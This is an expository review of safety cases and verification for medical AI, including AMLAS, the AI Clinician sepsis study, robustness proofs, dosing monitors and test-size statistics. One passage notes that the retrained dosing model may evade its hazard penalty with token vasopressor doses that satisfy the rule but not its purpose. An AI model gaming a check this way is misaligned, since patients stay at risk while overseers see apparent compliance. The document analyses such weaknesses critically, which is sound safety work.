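The stage 1 requirements don't mention machine learning. For the queue program, one might be that the program never causes a patient with a collapsed lung to wait more than an hour. Stage 2 turns this into a measurable requirement, such as a minimum sensitivity on adult scans. Hawkins and colleagues want this minimum to reflect how well human experts do the same task and how closely people check the program's output.

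In stage 3 the team states how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. A relevance requirement might limit the scans to types of X-ray machine used in British hospitals. Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney failure as an example of poor balance, because 93.6% of its training data came from men. Accuracy includes the accuracy of the labels, which can change a result a great deal. In a retinal study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when the researchers determined the right answer by having three specialists settle their disagreements instead of taking their majority vote.

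Developers train and tune the model on the development data and use the internal test data to choose between candidate models. The people who gather the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they hide this data until the developers consider the model ready for release. Developers who saw it earlier could fix the model's errors on those particular images without fixing the wider weakness that caused them.

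Going back a stage is harder with a learned model than with ordinary software, because a failed test rarely shows what to change. The team can look for a pattern in the errors and collect more data of the kind the model got wrong, but then has to train and test the model again.

Stage 6 has expanded since 2021. Paterson and colleagues now ask the team to record its assumptions about hardware, software libraries and incoming data, check them against the real platform, and repeat tests on it. They also want continuous monitoring of the model's performance against its requirements, and monitoring for changes in the surrounding organisation that could make those requirements wrong.

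AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the safety requirements given to that component are correct. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) offer a companion argument for the whole system in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. AMLAS also does not provide numbers. The open questions that Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the choice of data on safety grounds. As with the standards, a company can still choose a lenient pass mark, but it has to give its reasons where a reviewer can find them.

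*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared the method with practice at two healthcare manufacturers, using three one-hour workshops with each. One manufacturer's program acts as the second reader of mammograms, and the other's predicts which patients will need unplanned care. Both manufacturers accepted the idea of starting from system hazards, but neither explicitly derived the model's requirements from them. They mostly treated good accuracy figures as evidence of safety. The mammogram company said it had difficulty separating improved performance from improved safety.

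Developers naturally take this view, but it can mislead them. A program with better overall sensitivity is still less safe for a group of patients in whom it misses more cancers. Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare if it comes with extra guidance, though their sample was very small and one of the researchers had helped write AMLAS.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) applied the whole AMLAS method, independently of its developers, to a pedestrian-detecting emergency brake that runs in a simulator. AMLAS requires 34 separate items of evidence, and the safety case was large even though the set of driving conditions was deliberately minimal. Hospital software must handle far more varied conditions, so a small manufacturer may well struggle to afford a safety case of this kind.

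### The AI Clinician: a case report

The fullest medical example concerns the AI Clinician, the sepsis dosing program. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total reward. Its developers rewarded it when a patient in the records was alive 90 days after entering intensive care and penalised it when the patient had died. AMLAS mainly addresses learning from labelled examples, so the AI Clinician was a demanding test of the method.

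Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, began with the hazards. Doctors don't agree on the best treatment for sepsis, so the team asked which treatments were obviously dangerous. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four cases of giving too much or too little fluid or vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). They then searched 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records.

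| Hazard | Decision points with a patient at risk | Times clinicians took the unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| A: low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B: high blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, but no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D: normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

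Hazard A can be traced from start to finish:

| Link | What the team recorded |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Untreated low blood pressure, which can lead to organ failure and death |
| Requirement | When mean arterial pressure is below 55 mm Hg, the model should not recommend zero vasopressor together with 20 mL of fluid an hour or less |
| Data | 29,089 decision points with pressure below 55 |
| Design change | A 30-point penalty in training each time the unsafe action occurs |
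| Test | Count how often clinicians, the original model and the retrained model choose that action |
| Result | The original model chose it less often than clinicians did, and the retrained model less often still |
| Caveat | Doctors have no agreed threshold for low blood pressure |

The team sensibly addressed the caveat by repeating the comparison between clinicians and the original model over a range of blood pressure thresholds. The model made significantly fewer unsafe recommendations than the clinicians for hazards A, B and D, but the difference for hazard C was not significant.

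The totals for all four hazards were:

| Who chose the dose | Unsafe actions | Share of 984,269 decision points | Compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.04% | 6.6% fewer |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 1.92% | 11.9% fewer |

Some decisions fall under two hazards, which is probably why the four separate counts for clinicians add up to more than 21,489. The original model already accounted for more than half of the improvement over clinicians. The safety work removed another 1,150 unsafe recommendations, or 5.7% of the original model's total.

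### What the AI Clinician result can support

The retrained model still broke the safety requirements 18,929 times. A penalty makes an action less likely to be selected, but the model still selects it wherever its learned estimate of the benefit is larger than the penalty. Festor and colleagues found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 points was needed to change the model's behaviour. The morphine pump's motor, by contrast, has to stop at 10 mg whatever else is happening. A separate rule that blocked the four actions would enforce the requirements every time, but it would also deny those actions to the occasional patient who needs them.

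A model can also avoid a penalty without removing the danger behind it. A recommendation counts as Hazard A only if it includes no vasopressor, so even the smallest dose excludes it. The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure. They may be right, but their count can't show whether those doses would have been enough.

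The team counted unsafe actions in the training dataset, the same records from which the retrained model had learned to avoid them. AMLAS calls for results on data that played no part in training, first in stage 4 and again, with data hidden from the developers, in stage 5. By that standard, the drop from 20,079 to 18,929 unsafe actions shows that the penalty worked during training but is weak evidence that it would work for new patients.

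The records are also retrospective, so they show only what happened after the dose the clinician chose. Researchers can still estimate the value of a policy that nobody followed, and Festor and colleagues scored the clinicians at 0, the original model at 99.5 and the retrained model at 90. These scores are total reward, not survival rates. The team expected the retrained model to score lower because its reward included the new penalties. But the lower score could also mean worse treatment, and scoring both models with the original reward would have helped separate the two explanations. The team did not assess what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions, so fewer unsafe recommendations do not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

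Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were probably good ones. Those who left low blood pressure untreated tended to have patients with less organ failure, and may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Doctors sometimes deliberately raise blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. The team tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but accepted that some end-of-life patients remained. Such cases make clinicians look worse than they were and train the model to treat reasonable decisions as unsafe. Hazard A accounts for nearly three quarters of the clinicians' total, so the comparison depends heavily on a label that many doctors would dispute.

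The significance test has problems of its own. The team calculated

z = (p_AI − p_human) / √(2p(1 − p) / N)

where N is the number of decision points at risk, p_AI and p_human are the shares in which the model and the clinicians chose the unsafe action, and p is the average of the two. When p is near one half, a difference has to exceed about 5 percentage points to be significant for hazard C, with its 661 points, but only 0.8 for hazard A. The lack of a significant difference for C therefore reveals little. The formula also treats every decision as independent, though many came from the same patients and the model faced exactly the same cases as the clinicians. The p-values are less trustworthy than they look.

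Finally, the list includes only four hazards. Festor and colleagues name others that a finished system would have to cover, such as giving fluid quickly to patients with heart failure. Habli and colleagues had already pointed out that the AI Clinician ignores a patient's earlier states when making decisions, so it could recommend sudden jumps in vasopressor dose. The four hazards don't include this. Jia addressed it using a separate sepsis model, built a safety argument around sharp changes in dose, and compared the original and modified policies on a test dataset.

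Festor and colleagues left out two parts of AMLAS, data management and testing in the field, and described their approach as necessary but not sufficient. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues described how the team had worked on the same project. They wrote that scoping and requirements had been a significant challenge because sepsis and the setting in which doctors treat it are complex and uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work closely together to define unsafe treatment.

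The study supports the modest claim that, on the records it was trained on, the retrained model recommended four dangerous actions somewhat less often than clinicians took them. Because the team wrote down each link from hazard to result, critics can see which link is weak.

### Retinal referrals and prostate biopsies

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate stage 4 with a program that sorts patients with retinal disease into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation-only referrals. Sending an urgent patient home for observation is far worse than sending a semi-urgent one home, so a safety argument can't rest on overall accuracy. The developers also have to justify the threshold they choose to balance missed urgent cases against false alarms.

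For comparison, eight specialists classified the same cases. The program labelled urgent patients as routine 13 times, while one of the specialists did so 20 times. That supports a narrow sub-claim about one kind of error and one doctor. Hawkins and colleagues warn that there may be no single human standard to compare the program with, because specialists vary so much. They also suggest testing the program's explanations by showing clinicians its map of the retina without the diagnosis and checking whether they can interpret it.

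Jia, Verrill and colleagues begin *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* where the retinal example ends, with a product that regulators have already approved. They argue that approval gives confidence in how a manufacturer developed a system, but that new hazards can arise from how a hospital fits it into its work. Paterson and colleagues give an example that emerged during deployment, in which the program correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue on its map. An accuracy test would count this result as correct, but a pathologist who relied on the map could underestimate the extent of the cancer. After discovering the problem, the team returned to the hazard analysis in stage 1.

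Laher and colleagues noted that AMLAS places most of the responsibility for safe deployment on the manufacturer, who may never see how a particular department uses the product. This is probably the strongest argument for having hospitals, as well as manufacturers, write safety cases.

### Arguing towards a conclusion

Safety cases are prone to confirmation bias because their writers know the conclusion before they start. A developer who wants to show that a product is safe will tend to notice evidence in its favour, read ambiguous results generously and stop looking once the argument seems complete. A tidy diagram can make the bias worse by making a one-sided argument look like a proof. AECL's confidence in the Therac-25's modified switch shows how badly a manufacturer's own reasoning can go wrong.

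The AI Clinician study is open to this objection. Its authors included developers of the system and developers of AMLAS. The same team chose the hazards, adjusted the penalty until the model's behaviour changed, and measured the result on the same data. There is no sign of bad faith, and the team disclosed most of the weaknesses above, but this procedure was very likely to show an improvement.

One reply is independent review. Hawkins and colleagues want more separation between developers and verifiers as the possible harm grows, up to using different organisations. That would have caught the problem with the training data. But it costs money, and a manufacturer in Laher and colleagues' workshops warned that extra verification data might be hard to obtain. Independence from the people who wrote the method isn't enough either. Borg and colleagues had no part in writing AMLAS, but they built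 the braking system whose safety they argued for.

Developers can also include in the argument specific reasons to doubt its claims, which safety engineers call "defeaters". For hazard A, one defeater would be "the model may avoid this action only for patients in its training data", and another would be "a token dose of vasopressor satisfies the rule". The developers must answer each defeater with evidence or mark it as unresolved. This works best when somebody else supplies the defeaters, since developers may list only the doubts they know how to answer.

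A third reply is to keep testing the argument after release. Habli and colleagues argue that a fixed safety case can't account for changes in a clinic, partly because the program itself alters how people work and so undermines the assumptions in the case. For instance, if doctors come to trust a dosing program, the claim that they will catch its errors becomes weaker. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to revise confidence in an argument while the system runs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work in which monitoring can trigger new safety evaluations and renewed certification.

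Updating the safety case helps against confirmation bias only if the manufacturer has stated in advance which results would overturn the claim. Otherwise the manufacturer can explain away each bad month. In the collapsed-lung example, the safety case could state that the hospital will switch the program off if it misses more than 15% of collapsed lungs in any quarter. A reviewer could then check both the threshold and whether the hospital acted on it.

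### Language models as drafters

This paperwork takes scarce experts a great deal of time, much of it spent reading and cross-referencing documents, which language models do quickly. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the use of language models in safety engineering. The largest group, 29 papers, dealt with failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers consider how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Another 14 dealt with safety cases and the doubts about them.

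The models could quickly produce useful candidate hazards, but they often missed rare ones, repeated themselves, relied on unstated assumptions and proposed weak controls. Missing rare hazards is the most serious fault, because experts probably need the least help with common ones. In 38 of the 90 papers, researchers relied mainly on writing a good prompt. Only a small part of the literature dealt directly with medical devices.

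Some of these results are out of date because several of the studies tested GPT-4 Turbo, which current models have long surpassed. A newer model may well miss fewer hazards, but it still wouldn't have access to a company's unpublished design files, complaints and test reports unless someone supplied them. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore emphasize links to sources. They propose recording each hazard or control a model drafts with the source documents and their versions, the assumptions it depends on, any warning signs such as weak support, and the reviewer's decision.

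In one example, the maker of an infusion pump changes the software that detects a blocked line. The model retrieves the alarm requirement, earlier analyses, test results and complaints about slow alarms. It then drafts an entry describing a hazardous situation, in which a late alarm could leave the patient with too little of the drug before anyone responds, and records the assumption that staff rely mainly on this alarm. A qualified engineer reads the sources and can accept, reject, edit, merge or split the entry, giving a short reason for important decisions. In this case, the engineer merges it with an existing hazard but notes that the new alarm timing adds another cause and affects an earlier test.

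Checking is slower than drafting, and it has to include a search for hazards that the model left out. To catch these omissions, experts could list the hazards themselves before they see the model's list. Estimates of severity and probability need particular care, since a company can decide whether to add a control based on a plausible but unsupported number. Gangopadhyay and colleagues want engineers to treat such scores as suggestions only.

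Language models may be more useful as critics. Several of the reviewed papers used them to raise doubts about safety cases. A reviewer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few minutes, and a good one may expose a false claim. Because a model has no commercial interest in the product, its criticism could offset some of the developer's bias. But if the same model drafts the argument and then criticises it, it may overlook the same problems in both tasks.

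Gangopadhyay and colleagues have not yet tested their framework. They plan to compare it with simple prompting and with retrieval alone, using unpublished or newly built device cases so that the model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. Experts will prepare reference analyses, and the team will measure how many of the experts' hazards each method finds, how many of its claims lack support and how long the review takes. They will count a longer list of hazards as a success only if the review also improves or more of the entries have sources.

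## Mathematical evidence: proofs and statistical bounds

Mathematical proofs and statistical bounds are the most exact evidence a safety case can contain. Both are valid only when their assumptions hold, and those assumptions are harder to meet in medical AI than in conventional devices.

### Proving a property of a dialysis machine

In formal verification, engineers state a property in logic, build a mathematical model of the system, and prove that no behavior the model allows can violate the property. If the proof fails, the tools can often produce a counterexample, an exact sequence of events that violates the property.

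*Towards the Trustworthy Development of Active Medical Devices* (Mashkoor and Biro, 2015) does this for a dialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood by passing it through a filter alongside a fluid called dialysate. One requirement is that if the dialysate's temperature rises above 41°C during treatment, the software must disconnect the filter from the dialysate within 60 seconds and sound an alarm.

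The model uses Event-B, a notation that describes a system as a state (the temperature, the operating mode, whether the filter is connected) and a list of events that change it. The requirement became an invariant, a condition that must be true in every state. To prove an invariant, engineers show that it is true at the start and that no event can make it false. The proof covers treatments of any length, which testing can't do.

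Mashkoor and Biro added the requirements one at a time and proved at each step that the more detailed model kept the earlier properties. They found more errors while writing and reviewing the specification than while proving and animating it. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having to be precise.

A formula can still differ from the sentence it is meant to express. The published invariant is stricter than the original sentence because it requires the filter to be disconnected in every state where the dialysate is above 41°C, while the sentence allows 60 seconds. The tools would have proved a laxer formula just as readily.

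The researchers used another tool to translate the model into C code, and noted that nobody had proved that this translation preserves the safety properties. Engineers can avoid this problem by proving properties of the source code itself. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*. Each unit of code has a contract specifying what its callers must provide and what the unit then guarantees, and a prover checks the code against the contract for every permitted input. They cite the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, where proof replaced unit testing and the developers report no faults since 1998. Some of the team work for a verification company, which may explain their enthusiasm, but they accept that a proof means little if its requirements or model are wrong.

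### Local robustness and how a verifier checks it

Nobody can write an invariant for "this scan shows a tumour". Researchers who verify neural networks therefore usually prove something narrower, that small changes to an input leave the decision unchanged. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, give the standard definition. A network is locally robust at an input x if:

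for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, decision(x′) = decision(x)

The distance is usually the largest change to any single value. For an image, all the pixels may change at once, each by at most ε. The property is local because it covers only the inputs near a given one, so each patient's scan needs its own proof.

There are too many possible x′ to test one by one, so a verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer, until it has limits on the output. If even the worst output within those limits gives the same decision, the proof is complete.

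Suppose a toy network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output is max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a), and an output above 0.3 sets off an alarm. Neither difference can exceed 0.2, so each term lies between 0 and 0.2. Adding the two ranges gives an output between 0 and 0.4, which doesn't rule out an alarm. But a − b and b − a can't both be positive, so the output never exceeds 0.2. The calculated range is too wide because adding the ranges treats the two terms as if they could vary independently.

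The verifier can recover this connection by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the second term is zero and the output is at most 0.2. If b is larger, the first term is zero and the output is again at most 0.2. The alarm stays off in both cases, so the property holds.

Most networks contain thousands of these max(0, …) units. Each undecided unit, meaning one that could be either zero or positive within the permitted range, may double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about a million billion. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on one such verifier, likewise describes the computation needed for exact analysis as exponential in the number of undecided units. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says that complete verifiers always reach an answer eventually but scale badly, while incomplete ones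 are faster but too imprecise to prove much about deep networks. If a verifier runs out of time or is too imprecise to reach an answer, its result doesn't show whether the network is safe.

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, tested verifiers on networks of different sizes that read handwritten digits. With two layers of 50 units, an incomplete verifier took 0.2 seconds per image and proved robustness for 90.5% of images. With eight layers of 200 units, it took 16 seconds per image and proved robustness for 22.5%. An exact verifier, given ten minutes per case, failed to finish 954 of 1,800 cases on the smaller network.

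Tools have improved since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that included problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of those problems alter a single pixel, which leaves few units undecided.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this may reduce its accuracy. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 95% of the images in one set of small colour photographs. One of the competition's networks classified 83.5% of them correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% of the set would still be classified correctly if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. For a network trained for changes of 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A hospital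 would have little reason to accept such a drop in accuracy in exchange for a proof about tiny changes.

### What researchers have proved about medical models

**Physiological signals.** Baninajjar and colleagues also worked on detecting epileptic seizures from brain recordings and abnormal rhythms from heart recordings, with a separate small network for each patient. The seizure networks had 2,048 inputs, two convolutional layers with 3 and 5 filters, and a layer of 40 units. The heart networks were smaller. The researchers set as many of each network's weights to zero as they could without changing its decisions on held-out recordings, which tightens the ranges.

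Verifiers could then prove robustness for up to 24 times as many seizure recordings and 34 times as many heart recordings. Average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for seizures and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% for heart rhythms. The seizure figures rest on little data, because patients had 252 recordings on average and only a fifth were for testing, so a typical network was tested on about 50.

Exact methods can't yet handle the large networks that outline organs pixel by pixel in medical images. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) instead gave a probabilistic guarantee for a 14.8-million-parameter network that marks the lungs on chest X-rays. They sampled 8,000 randomly altered versions of an X-ray and used the network's outputs to set limits. With 99.7% confidence, the outputs for at least 99.9% of further versions sampled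 in the same way will stay within those limits. The analysis took 5.6 minutes on average.

This guarantee is weaker than a proof, because the remaining 0.1% could include the most harmful alterations, and a real scanner fault may not resemble the random alterations. The 8,000 samples are also all versions of the same X-ray, so they don't show how the network will perform on another patient's X-ray.

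**Drug dosing.** The antibiotic vancomycin can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and about 9,000 parameters. They set out to prove that the concentration would never exceed a toxic limit, however long treatment lasted.

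Network verifiers can't reason about treatment of unlimited length, so the team divided the work:

1. They found a rule for a single dose. The current concentration, plus the highest rise the new dose can cause, must not exceed the limit.
2. A verifier checked that the network obeys this rule for every permitted combination of inputs, such as ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg.
3. In Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, they showed that the rule is enough. By the time of the next dose the earlier doses have passed their peak, so their combined concentration can only fall. If the new dose fits under the limit at that moment, it will fit later too.

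*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt et al., 2026) uses a similar dosing network to argue for this division, in which a general-purpose proof assistant handles the calculus.

The result is impressive as mathematics but far from clinical use. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them. The same proof would hold for a controller that gave almost no drug. They model the body as a single container and assume that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for most severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Their formula for total concentration also counts only the controller's doses, so any vancomycin already in the blood affects the first dose, but the formula leaves it out of the total.

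The team proved that the network meets its specification S, and showed that S guarantees the requirement R if the domain assumptions D are true (D, S ⊨ R). One of these assumptions is that the patient clears vancomycin at a fixed rate. The kidneys clear most of the drug, which can injure them, so the treatment could make D false.

### Blocking unsafe outputs

The single-dose rule also suggests a cheaper way to get the same protection. In the team's model, the rise in concentration is proportional to the dose. If each milligram raises the peak by g, the largest safe dose is:

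(limit − current concentration) / g

In an invented example, the limit is 20 mg per litre, the patient is at 14 mg per litre, and each 100 mg of the drug adds 0.8 mg per litre. The largest safe dose is then 750 mg. If the network proposes 1,000 mg, a small separate program called a runtime monitor can cut the dose to 750 mg or refuse it and call a nurse. The monitor needs only a few lines of code, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods however large the network is, and they can retrain the network without repeating the proof. A monitor stops every dose that breaks the rule, whereas the AI Clinician's penalties only discouraged unsafe doses.

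The monitor must sit between the model and the pump so that no dose can bypass it. Like the proof, it depends on correct measurements. It also needs a safe fallback, which can be hard to choose. In automated insulin delivery, withholding insulin for an hour is usually right when blood sugar is low, but withholding it for a day could kill someone with type 1 diabetes. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) is about monitors for these systems, and *GlucOS* (2024) is about their security and correctness. Malhotra and colleagues would also use monitors to check whether a proof's assumptions hold, which for vancomycin might include the rate of clearance.

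Monitors work well for dosing because an overdose is easy to define. A monitor for a cancer detector could reject a lung nodule marked outside the lung, or a scan from an unsupported machine. It could not identify a tumour that the detector missed without detecting the tumour itself.

### What a proof leaves out

Patients care most about whether the diagnosis is correct, but this property has no formal statement. Local robustness compares a network's decision on one input with its decision on a nearby input. Because the definition does not include the patient's actual condition, a network that labels every scan healthy is perfectly robust.

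The distance ε is also a poor measure of clinical difference. A few slightly brighter pixels could be an early tumour, which should change the decision. Tilting the patient by two degrees changes thousands of pixels by far more than ε, but the decision should stay the same. Some researchers verify robustness to realistic changes, but only over very small ranges. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

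Another benchmark in the contest comes from a filter for harmful advice from medical chatbots. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies them. The verifier must prove that every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings gets the same label. Even a successful proof does not cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

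Verifiers can be wrong too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in the design and code of earlier tools. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold for the running program. Converting a model for clinical use can change its numbers further. Le and Cao cite a test of such rounding problems in which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

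One sensible precaution is to run two independently written verifiers, which are becoming easier to write. Two people at Stony Brook University built the runner-up in the 2026 competition in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so an error-prone tool would be unlikely to place second.

Proof works well in medical AI for dose limits, alarms and interlocks, where people can say exactly what must never happen. To measure diagnostic accuracy, developers have to count errors on patients whose condition they already know.

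### How many cases a test needs

Some failures should be so rare that a good test finds none, such as a dosing program proposing ten times the right amount. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, and for large n it is very close to:

3 / n

If a device has no failures in 300 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,750 cases in total if one failure occurs. A good device can also fail such a test by chance. A device that fails once in 10,000 cases on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

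Hashemi and colleagues' guarantee comes from almost the same calculation. Their method left one of the 8,000 samples outside the limits. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing at most one sample outside would be 0.3%, which gives the 99.7% confidence.

For errors that developers expect, such as missed tumours, the aim is to estimate the rate. If sensitivity is about 90% and the team wants to know it to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, the usual formula gives:

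n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385

These 385 patients must all have the disease, because healthy patients provide no information about sensitivity. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many.

| What the team wants to show | Cases it needs |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000, with no failures | About 3,000 |
| Sensitivity of 90%, to within 3 points | About 385 patients with the disease |
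| The same, testing consecutive patients at 1% prevalence | About 38,500 patients |
| The same for a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients | About 770,000 patients |

The last row assumes the disease is equally common in the subgroup. A hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year would need nearly eight years to collect that many. This helps explain why developers often report overall sensitivity precisely but say little about smaller groups.

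### Selected cases and reused test sets

All of these calculations rely on two assumptions that often fail: that the test cases are independent, and that they come from the patient population on which hospitals will use the device.

Scans from the same person are not independent. Suppose a team tests 3,000 scans, ten from each of 300 patients, and whatever makes the program fail on one of a patient's scans makes it fail on all ten. The test then contains only 300 independent cases, so if the program never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000.

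Selection bias is harder to avoid, since few teams can test 38,500 consecutive patients. Most teams take known cancers from an archive and add healthy scans. The archive is likely to contain too many obvious cancers, because doctors missed some of the subtle ones. Suppose a program finds 95% of obvious tumours and 60% of subtle ones. If a tenth of the archive's tumours are subtle, its measured sensitivity is 91.5%. If half the tumours in the clinic are subtle, its real sensitivity there is 77.5%. Adding more archive cases would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. Even a well-chosen sample can become unrepresentative through drift.

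Reusing a test set causes a less visible problem. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a program on the same 3,000 cases, and each version truly fails once in 1,000 cases. Any one version has about a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the team may release it and claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Versions of the same program tend to fail on the same cases, so the real chance is probably lower, but still likely well above 5%.

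Le and Cao trained ten digit-reading networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at one value of ε, a verifier could prove robustness for an average of 54.3% of 100 images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. By comparison, the improvements claimed in 11 papers on robust training were all under 10 points, and none of those papers reported confidence intervals.

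A developer could train ten networks and keep the best. To check whether this would work, Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves. For digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. For a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so a network picked for its score on one half might not stand out on the other. The study covered only ten seeds and one small type of network, but it shows that even a score made up of proofs depends on which images were sampled, and so has the same uncertainty as any other test result.

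The safest remedy is a new test set for each release. AMLAS comes close to this by hiding the verification data from developers. If new patients are too scarce, a team can compensate for repeated attempts with a larger test. To allow up to 20 versions and keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5%, the team must limit the risk for each version to 0.25%, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 6/n. The team then needs about 6,000 cases without a failure instead of 3,000. This correction works only if the developers learn nothing between attempts except that the last version failed. If they look at which patients it got wrong and change the program in response, they need new patients for the next test.

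## Experiments on the steps from trained model to installed software

A test result applies only to the model that was tested, running in the program used for the test. Hospitals usually run an installed model, which is the trained model after conversion and optimisation. It often runs on a different chip and receives its images through different code. Each step from the trained model to the installed one is a controlled transformation, and a fault in any step can leave a hospital with software that, in effect, nobody has tested.

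The steps after training are easier to check than almost anything else about a learned program, because the correct output is whatever the trained model produces. Engineers can give the same X-ray to the trained model and the installed one and compare the answers, without needing a radiologist or a label. The table shows each step for the collapsed-lung program.

| Step | What it should preserve | How engineers can check it | Record that makes it repeatable |
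|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition and preprocessing | The pixel values and proportions the model saw in development | Run the same X-rays through the development code and the clinic's code, and compare the results | Every operation in order, its settings and the version of each software library |
| Labelling | The match between scan and label, and the meaning of the label | A second reader labels a sample without seeing the first labels | Instructions, readers and the rule for settling disagreements |
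| Training | The agreed recipe, since the model has no earlier behaviour to preserve | Train with several random seeds and compare the answers patient by patient | Versions of data and code, settings, seeds and hardware |
| Export to an exchange format | The calculation the trained model performs | Compare outputs on the same X-rays | Both files, the converter's version and its options |
| Compression | The decisions, since the numbers have to change | Compare decisions, especially near the alarm threshold | The compression settings and the scans used to choose them |
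| Compilation | The decisions of the compressed model | Repeat the comparison on the chip the hospital will use | Compiler version, options and chip |
| Integration | The meaning of the output, and the right patient | Send known X-rays all the way from the scanner to the reading list | Configuration of the connected systems and a dated test report |

### Preprocessing in development and in the clinic

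Hospitals store scans in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and software converts the stored values before a radiologist sees the image. *MIRROR* (2026), a paper on a radiology system, lists three conversions: rescaling the values (for CT, into units of density), selecting the range of brightness to display, and, in some files, swapping black and white. If the clinic's software skips a required swap, the model receives a photographic negative. A radiologist would notice the error at once, but the model would still give an answer.

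Tixier, Lopez-Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reproducibility and Deploying Models with the Image2Radiomics Framework*, measured how such mismatches affect a model for detecting a type of pancreatic tumour on CT. They first rebuilt the original preprocessing in new software, and the model gave exactly the same probability as before for all 94 test patients. They then made nine changes to the preprocessing, one at a time.

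Without retraining, the altered versions disagreed with the original model on up to 45% of patients. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with a tumour above a random patient without one, fell from 0.87 to as low as 0.71. The largest effects came from leaving out the brightness range or the resampling that gives every scan the same resolution, and a competent team would be unlikely to leave out either. Smaller changes, such as using a different formula to group brightness values, changed 2% to 4% of the classifications.

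Tixier and colleagues did what should have been the same resampling with a different software library, then retrained the model. The new model disagreed with the original on 21% of patients, and they couldn't explain why. Retraining may account for part of the difference, and the study covers only one model, of a kind that may be unusually sensitive. Still, a description like "resampled to 1 mm" is not enough for another team to reproduce the step.

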